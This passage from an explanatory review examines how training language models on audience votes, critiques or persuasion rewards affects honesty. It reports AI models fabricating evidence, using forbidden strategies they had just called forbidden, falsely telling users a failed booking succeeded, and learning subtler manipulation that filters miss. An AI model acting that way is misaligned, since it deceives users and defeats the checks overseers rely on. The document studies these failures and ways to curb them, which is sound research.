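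The critiques gave the model finer control. On one test, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when the prompt contained a positive critique and 17.1% when it contained a negative one. As a side effect, critiques that praised conciseness made its answers shorter and shorter over repeated rounds, until Luo and colleagues filtered out those critiques.

In the second row of the table, training the model only to predict the critique made it much worse than no training at all. This is a concern for TFB, whose extra term trains the model to do the same thing. Luo and colleagues note that the method can work with detailed, high-quality critiques, and that theirs were brief. TFB also keeps the RFT loss, which presumably protects the model's ability to write pitches. Still, because there are twenty comments for every winning response, it would be worth testing more values of the weight $\lambda$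 than the one El and Zou report.

### Predicting comments alongside a reward

The method most similar to TFB comes from Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. It also trains a model to predict critiques of its own responses, but adds this task to reinforcement learning with a real reward. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of El and Zou's two models, and a much larger Qwen model to write the critiques.

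Their second method has the model revise its response after reading the critique, then trains it to write something like the revision without seeing any critique. On two tests of creative writing, with language models as judges and scores out of ten, the results were:

| Training | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO and predicting critiques | 8.40 | 6.39 |
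| Learning from revisions | 8.80 | 6.71 |

Both methods beat GRPO alone. On a logic puzzle, predicting critiques raised accuracy from GRPO's 37.3% to 88.0%. This is much stronger evidence that predicting feedback helps than El and Zou's win rates are. It also suggests that a prediction task can improve a model's writing through shared parameters.

Part of their explanation doesn't apply to sales pitches, though. When only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, a model needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to learn anything from the reward. The untrained Llama solved 5.8% of the logic puzzles, and critiques let it learn from its failed attempts too. In El and Zou's data, every decided vote has a winner, so RFT always has successes to train on.

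Song and colleagues also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct. Learning from revisions then worked much less well. They didn't run this control for predicting critiques, so predicting critiques could help mainly by exposing Llama to a larger model's writing. The same doubt applies to TFB.

A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own draft and revise it, though El and Zou didn't try this. Song and colleagues found that revising this way improved answers for a few rounds before the gains levelled off. A TFB model could write two pitches, predict what twenty shoppers would think of them, and use those predictions to write a third.

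### Revisions and corrections

Learning from revisions removes a limit of RFT, which can only select among pitches the model already writes. If neither pitch mentions the guarantee, a shopper can still ask about refunds. The model can then find the guarantee in the description, add it to its revision, and learn to include it from the start. The procedure could go wrong if she asks about battery life and the description doesn't give it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained to respond to critiques may also follow incorrect ones.

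Self-distillation uses the comment without writing a new response. In the version by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model reads the feedback and then recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt. The training signal for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid a, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid a, y_{<t})}$$

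where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. Suppose the shopper's comment calls the adventure line silly. The probability of the word "adventure" might fall from 0.20 to 0.05 once the model has read this, which gives a signal of −1.39. The probability of "guarantee" might go from 0.30 to 0.33, for a signal of about +0.10. Training would then discourage the adventure line and leave the guarantee almost unchanged. This is much closer to a process reward than TFB is, because the comment produces a separate number for each part of the pitch.

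Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on programming problems with Qwen3-8B, the other model that El and Zou trained. The model reached 48.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 41.2% with GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and sometimes a correct solution from another of the model's attempts, so the gain isn't due to written comments alone. A shopper's comment may also be a less reliable account of what went wrong than an error message.

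How closely the feedback follows the response also matters. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared different kinds of feedback on a model's reasoning. A step-by-step critique beat GRPO by 16.11 points and beat showing the model a reference solution by 5.27 points. The critique changed the model's behaviour mainly at the steps that had failed, while the reference solution pushed the model to change every token, including correct ones, because its wording was different throughout.

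The thoughts of El and Zou's shoppers are general impressions of two whole pitches. To get something closer to a step-by-step critique, an experimenter could ask the shoppers to comment on each sentence. But they would probably then find something to say even about sentences that made no difference to their choice.

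## When the preferred output is the misleading one

The simulated shoppers never see the product description, so an invented selling point can win their votes as easily as a real one. To see whether training on those votes made the models less honest, El and Zou had a stronger model, gpt-4o, check the messages for harmful content. For each message, gpt-4o reads the anchor and the message, then answers five yes-or-no questions, or probes, that El and Zou wrote.

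### The five probes

The sales probe checks for misrepresentation and takes its wording from the American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. The elections task has a disinformation probe and a populism probe, which checks for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". The social media task has the same disinformation probe and another for posts that encourage dangerous or illegal acts.

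These are the percentages of messages that gpt-4o flagged for the models trained on the biographic audience. The relative change from the baseline is in brackets.

| Probe and model | Baseline | RFT | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation, Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| Sales misrepresentation, Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Elections populism, Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
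| Elections populism, Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Elections disinformation, Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
| Elections disinformation, Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Social media disinformation, Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| Social media disinformation, Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement, Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
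| Unsafe encouragement, Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |

Eighteen of the twenty changes are increases. The largest is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 41 with RFT and 49 with text feedback. Llama's number on the same task fell from about 80 to 68 with RFT and 57 with text feedback.

One of El and Zou's examples is a pitch for a protective case for a Garmin watch. The baseline's pitch doesn't mention the material. The RFT model's pitch refers to "high-quality materials", and the TFB model's to "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone. Another example uses a news article that reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The RFT model's post repeated that figure, while the TFB model's post gave it as 80.

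El and Zou call this pattern Moloch's Bargain, in which a model gains a competitive advantage but becomes less aligned, meaning it behaves less as its developers intend. They stress that the prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source. They think companies and campaigns that train on audience approval could end up in a race to the bottom, and that preventing this will take stronger governance and better incentives.

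### What the probes measure

The disinformation probe counts a message as disinformation only if it contains a number that isn't in the source. If an article about Roger Federer doesn't give his age, a post that states his correct age counts as disinformation. The silicone claim wouldn't count, because it contains no number, and neither would an invented quotation. The altered death toll does count, although an article that says "at least 78" doesn't rule out 80 deaths.

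The probe also measures the share of posts with an unsupported number, not the share of numbers that are unsupported. Suppose 20% of posts contain a figure, and one in ten of those posts has a figure that isn't in the article. The probe would flag 2% of posts. If users like specific figures, and training raises the share of posts that contain one to 40%, the probe would flag 4%, even if it's still one in ten posts with figures that has an unsupported one. The Quetta posts fit this pattern, since the baseline gave no casualty figures and both trained models did.

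Populist language can be accurate. In the elections example, the baseline calls the politician a "defender of our Constitution", while the RFT and TFB models both write about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Two separately trained models used the same words, so the phrase probably comes from the politician's own biography. El and Zou count populism as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people. These concerns are reasonable, but they are not about whether the language is true.

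The misrepresentation probe's wording covers whether the pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. The probe doesn't directly check whether each claim matches the description. A pitch that invents a battery life is deceptive but doesn't recommend deception to anyone, so the result depends on how broadly gpt-4o applies that wording.

El and Zou checked gpt-4o's answers by hand on 100 messages, ten positive and ten negative for each probe. Agreement was good for four probes, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.89 to 0.91. For unsafe encouragement the score was 0.75, because gpt-4o and the annotators disagreed on four of the ten positives. The check supports the claim that gpt-4o applies the questions much as people would, but it doesn't test whether an unlisted number is a good definition of disinformation.

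### How strong the evidence is

Some of the percentages reflect changes in very few messages. Llama's 5.7% rise in misrepresentation is about one extra pitch in 1,024, and Qwen's 57.1% rise is about five. As in the earlier example with three kinds of pitch, a small absolute change in something rare is a large relative change.

If the messages before and after training were independent samples, only three of the twenty changes would exceed the 95% margin of sampling error. All three are on the social media disinformation probe: Qwen's two increases and Llama's decrease with text feedback, which barely exceeds the margin. Comparing the messages anchor by anchor might reveal more, because the models wrote about the same products, politicians and articles before and after training.

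El and Zou ran each probe three times on the same messages, so the spread they report shows how consistent gpt-4o is, not how much the results would change with new messages or a new training run. The three runs flagged 4.98%, 3.23% and 3.71% of Qwen's RFT posts, even though whether a number appears in an article has a definite answer.

The second set of results gives a rough idea of how much the rates change with new messages. The baselines were never trained on either audience, so their rates should be about the same in the biographic and demographic results. But Llama's baseline rate of social media disinformation is 7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other. Its baseline populism rates are 23.02% and 20.87%. That 2.15-point gap is larger than the 1.43-point increase in populism from RFT with the biographic audience.

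The probe results also depend on the audience. These are the average relative changes across both models and both training methods:

| Probe | Biographic audience | Demographic audience |
|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Elections populism | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Elections disinformation | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Social media disinformation | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement | +22.1% | −5.7% |

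Populism and misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, and El and Zou describe these two results as robust. The evidence is stronger for populism because it involves hundreds of messages. With both models and both audiences combined, RFT raised the number of pitches flagged for misrepresentation from about 70 to about 80 out of 4,096, which could easily be chance.

Qwen's results for social media disinformation show that a single figure can be unreliable. With the demographic audience, RFT reduced the rate from 2.70% to 2.38%, so the 139.2% rise did not recur. Text feedback gave a more consistent result, with a rate of 4.79% for both audiences, well above either baseline.

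El and Zou suggest that exaggeration and populism appeal to almost everyone, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement may appeal to people with particular outlooks and life experiences, which the biographies include but the demographic profiles don't. This is possible, but noise could produce the same pattern.

Besides the mismatched sales figures, the abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs Llama's gain in elections with harms from Qwen:

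| Gain in the abstract | Harm given with it | Harm for the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, 6.3% (Llama, RFT) | Misrepresentation, +14.0% (Llama, TFB) | +5.7% |
| Elections, 4.9% (Llama, TFB) | Disinformation, +22.3% (Qwen, RFT) | +26.2% |
| Elections, 4.9% (Llama, TFB) | Populism, +12.5% (Qwen, RFT) | +8.5% |
| Social media, 7.5% (Qwen, TFB) | Disinformation, +188.6% (Qwen, TFB) | +188.6% |

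The correct pairs make the trade-off look milder for sales and populism and slightly worse for disinformation in elections.

El and Zou also report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases. Each case is one model on one probe and has only three points, which are the baseline (at zero on both axes), the RFT model and the TFB model. In sales, Llama's RFT model won slightly more often than its TFB model and misrepresented products less often. The correlation across the three points is still 0.78, because both trained models are above the baseline on both measures.

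The results are good evidence of more populist language and, with text feedback, of more unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts. They are much weaker evidence that RFT makes models misrepresent products.

### Whether missing reasons explain the harm

Pitches that invent a battery life can become more common because shoppers like the invented claim, or because the claim appears in vivid pitches that would win without it. Knowing the shoppers' reasons could reduce the harm only if vividness is the cause, since training could then favor vivid pitches that leave out the invention. If shoppers like the claim itself, the model would learn from their reasons that inventing a battery life works.

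Text feedback (TFB), which supplied the shoppers' reasons, had a higher flagged share than RFT in 13 of 20 comparisons across both audiences, a lower share in five and the same share in two. The difference may be chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if each of the 18 unequal comparisons were equally likely to go either way. Still, there is no sign that the reasons reduced the harm.

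This isn't a decisive test, because TFB only trains the model to predict the comments. A better method might use the same comments to remove invented details that shoppers don't care about.

No method could use audience votes and explanations to remove every invented claim. Suppose a shop sells two watches, one with a three-day battery and one with a battery that lasts a day and a half, and uses the same pitch for both, promising three days. Shoppers who see only the pitch will vote the same way for both watches and give the same reasons. Even if a shopper correctly explains that she chose the pitch for the battery life, neither her vote nor her explanation could show which pitch is false.

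Real buyers can check a claim, and El and Zou suggest that training on their choices might therefore reduce the problem.

### A reward for changing beliefs

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a more informative reward than a majority label. They trained models to act as the prosecutor in 1,121 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and kept another 100 for testing. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one a juror, played by another language model, estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty.

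Training used GRPO, with a reward equal to the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for following the required format. A probability with two decimal places can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a binary label.

The models became much more persuasive. With a "stubborn" juror who starts at 10%, the average increase in probability went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B. They also invented far more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model cited a surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the collection end in 1913.

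Fabrication also increased on two tasks that were not part of the training, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

The set-up makes lying easy. The juror can't see the evidence list and is told that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true. The prosecutor's prompt asks it to be honest, but honesty doesn't affect the reward. Wei and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on binary labels, so they can't show whether the graded reward caused more or less fabrication than a binary one would have. Their result does show that a model can receive a detailed signal about persuasion and still become much less truthful.

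To find out which persuasion strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues had a judge model look for 42 of them in 8,800 sets of arguments. They classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. They then measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of prompt.

The adjustment matters because prosecutors might fabricate more when the real evidence is weak. Consider two hypothetical cases with 100 sets of arguments each:

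| | Arguments with fabrication | Average belief with it | Average belief without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case | 20 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Weak case | 80 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

In both cases, belief is higher with fabrication. But if we pool the two cases, the average belief is 0.50 with fabrication and 0.70 without it, so fabrication appears to backfire. Wei and colleagues avoid this mistake by subtracting the average effect of each case and each experimental set-up from both the beliefs and the use of the strategy before calculating the correlation.

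Three misaligned strategies were among those with the highest correlations: false information, misrepresenting real evidence, and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe). Training also increased these three the most. Some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument, had high correlations too, so the reward didn't require dishonesty, but it didn't favor honest strategies either. The correlations don't prove that fabrication caused the higher beliefs, because an argument can use several strategies at once. But as with RFT, training can make a feature more common even if it is only correlated with success.

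When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, later versions judged more of the same claims to be true than earlier versions did. Training on persuasion had apparently made the models worse at telling real evidence from invented evidence, so some of the fabrication wasn't knowing deception.

Models also mislead without this kind of training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between language models running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, although the instructions didn't mention deception. RFT can only select from what a model already writes, and this result suggests that misleading messages are often among the options.

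### Evidence from real users

A related problem arose on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had introduced an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A trial with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Although the ratings were binary and came without reasons, the flaw OpenAI identified in them was their tendency to favour agreeable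 answers. Since the update combined several changes, it's hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured both persuasion and accuracy in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With Llama models, this moved people's opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Their closest equivalent to RFT, fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, raised accuracy by 4.89 points and had no clear effect on persuasion. The pool of conversations included some by GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned accuracy from a stronger model, which can't happen when a model trains on its own output. Telling the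 largest Llama model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, and the methods that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones.

This agrees with one explanation of Qwen's social media results, that the audience liked specific figures and more figures meant more mistakes. If that explanation is right, shoppers' reasons would help only to a limited extent, because "it had lots of detail" is a good reason to like a message whether or not the details are right.

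Using more of the preference data doesn't always make a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested texts from several models on 835 people. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of training on pairs of winning and losing arguments added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

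### Penalties for misleading strategies

If the reward lacks a requirement to be truthful, a developer can add one. Wei and colleagues changed theirs to

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{11} x_k$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's initial and final probabilities and $r_f$ is the score for correct formatting. The variable $x_k$ is 1 if the judge model finds misaligned strategy $k$ in the arguments and 0 if it doesn't. With a stubborn juror, the most a prosecutor can gain from persuasion is 0.9, so three misaligned strategies cancel even a perfect result. A single one is worth using only if it raises the probability by more than 0.3.

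After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut misaligned strategies per trial by 56.7% for Qwen3-4B and 55.3% for Qwen3-8B, but the models' persuasive effect grew by only 27.3% and 26.0%. Without the penalty, in runs that started from a simpler prompt, it had grown by about 76% and 132%. Some of the original gain evidently depended on tactics that the penalty discouraged, although the penalised models may also have failed to find good honest arguments.

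The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, such as fabrication and misrepresentation. This may be partly because $x_k$ records only whether a strategy occurs, so six fabricated claims receive the same penalty as one. Penalizing each false claim would make the total penalty rise with the number of false claims.

Before the main training, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 614 sets of arguments in which the judge found no misaligned strategy, and told the models which strategies were acceptable. When the arguments came from GPT-5.4-mini, this initially reduced Qwen3-4B's misaligned strategies by 45.1%, but most of the improvement soon faded when training used only the belief reward. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden just before using it.

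Combining the clean examples with the penalty worked best. Misaligned strategies fell by 72.1% for Qwen3-4B and 60.5% for Qwen3-8B, while persuasion improved by 31.0% and 48.5%, respectively.

In another experiment, the models practiced telling real evidence from fabrications while they continued to train on the belief reward. They became almost perfect at spotting fabricated claims, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. This is probably the best evidence that missing information isn't the whole problem, because the models had learned which claims were false and were still rewarded for making them.

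The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, applied the penalties and judged the final results, so a prosecutor could learn to mislead in ways that this model overlooks. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own, and the sample didn't include models trained on the belief reward alone.

### Filtering the winners

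RFT has no negative rewards, so its simplest equivalent of a penalty is a filter. After the vote, the shop compares the winning pitch with the product description and leaves the pitch out of the training set if it makes an unsupported claim. The description then serves somewhat like the answer key in STaR, although this check covers only accuracy.

Let $A(m)$ be the probability that pitch $m$ passes the filter. With perfect learning, the update rule becomes

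$$\pi_1(m) = \frac{\pi_0(m)\,W(m)\,A(m)}{\sum_{m'} \pi_0(m')\,W(m')\,A(m')}$$

A pitch now has to win votes and pass the check. In the example with three kinds of pitch, 10% of the baseline's pitches contained an invented detail, and ordinary RFT raised this to 13%. If every accurate pitch passes, the result depends on how many invented details the filter catches:

| Inventions caught | Share of pitches with an invented detail after one round |
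|---|---|
| None | 13.0% |
| 26% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 2.9% |
| All | 0% |

Even a mediocre filter can therefore reverse the direction of training, because it needs to catch only about a quarter of the inventions to cancel their advantage with the audience.

The bigger problem is commercial. With a perfect filter, the new model's pitches would beat the old model's only 48.8% of the time, because some of the old model's pitches contain invented claims that shoppers like. A shop that looks only at win rates would conclude that the filter had made its model worse.

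Filtering also favours the inventions that the filter misses. Suppose half of the invented details are crude and half are subtle, and the filter catches 95% of the crude ones but only 20% of the subtle ones. After one round, the crude inventions fall from 5% of pitches to 0.4%, but the subtle ones rise from 5% to 5.6%. El and Zou's disinformation probe would have this problem if a shop used it as a filter, because it would remove invented numbers but let "silicone" through.

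El and Zou suggest using probes during training to suppress misleading messages, but they didn't test this, and they warn that no set of probes can cover every kind of harm. The closest test of a filter on its own is a version of Wei and colleagues' experiment that fine-tuned each model on its own clean arguments. Perfect learning would have removed misaligned strategies, but these strategies fell by 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and 27.2% for Qwen3-8B, and part of that drop came from new instructions in the prompt. A single round of real fine-tuning may remove far fewer inventions than the table suggests.

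In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done and gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Most of the experiments used a training method that learns from bad ratings as well as good ones, but preliminary tests gave similar results with a variant of expert iteration, which, like RFT, trains on selected outputs.

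They then had language models act as judges and remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, and worked somewhat better than mixing in ordinary safety training. In others it backfired, and the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The calculation above would predict this for a filter that consistently misses some kinds of problematic conversations, especially over repeated rounds.
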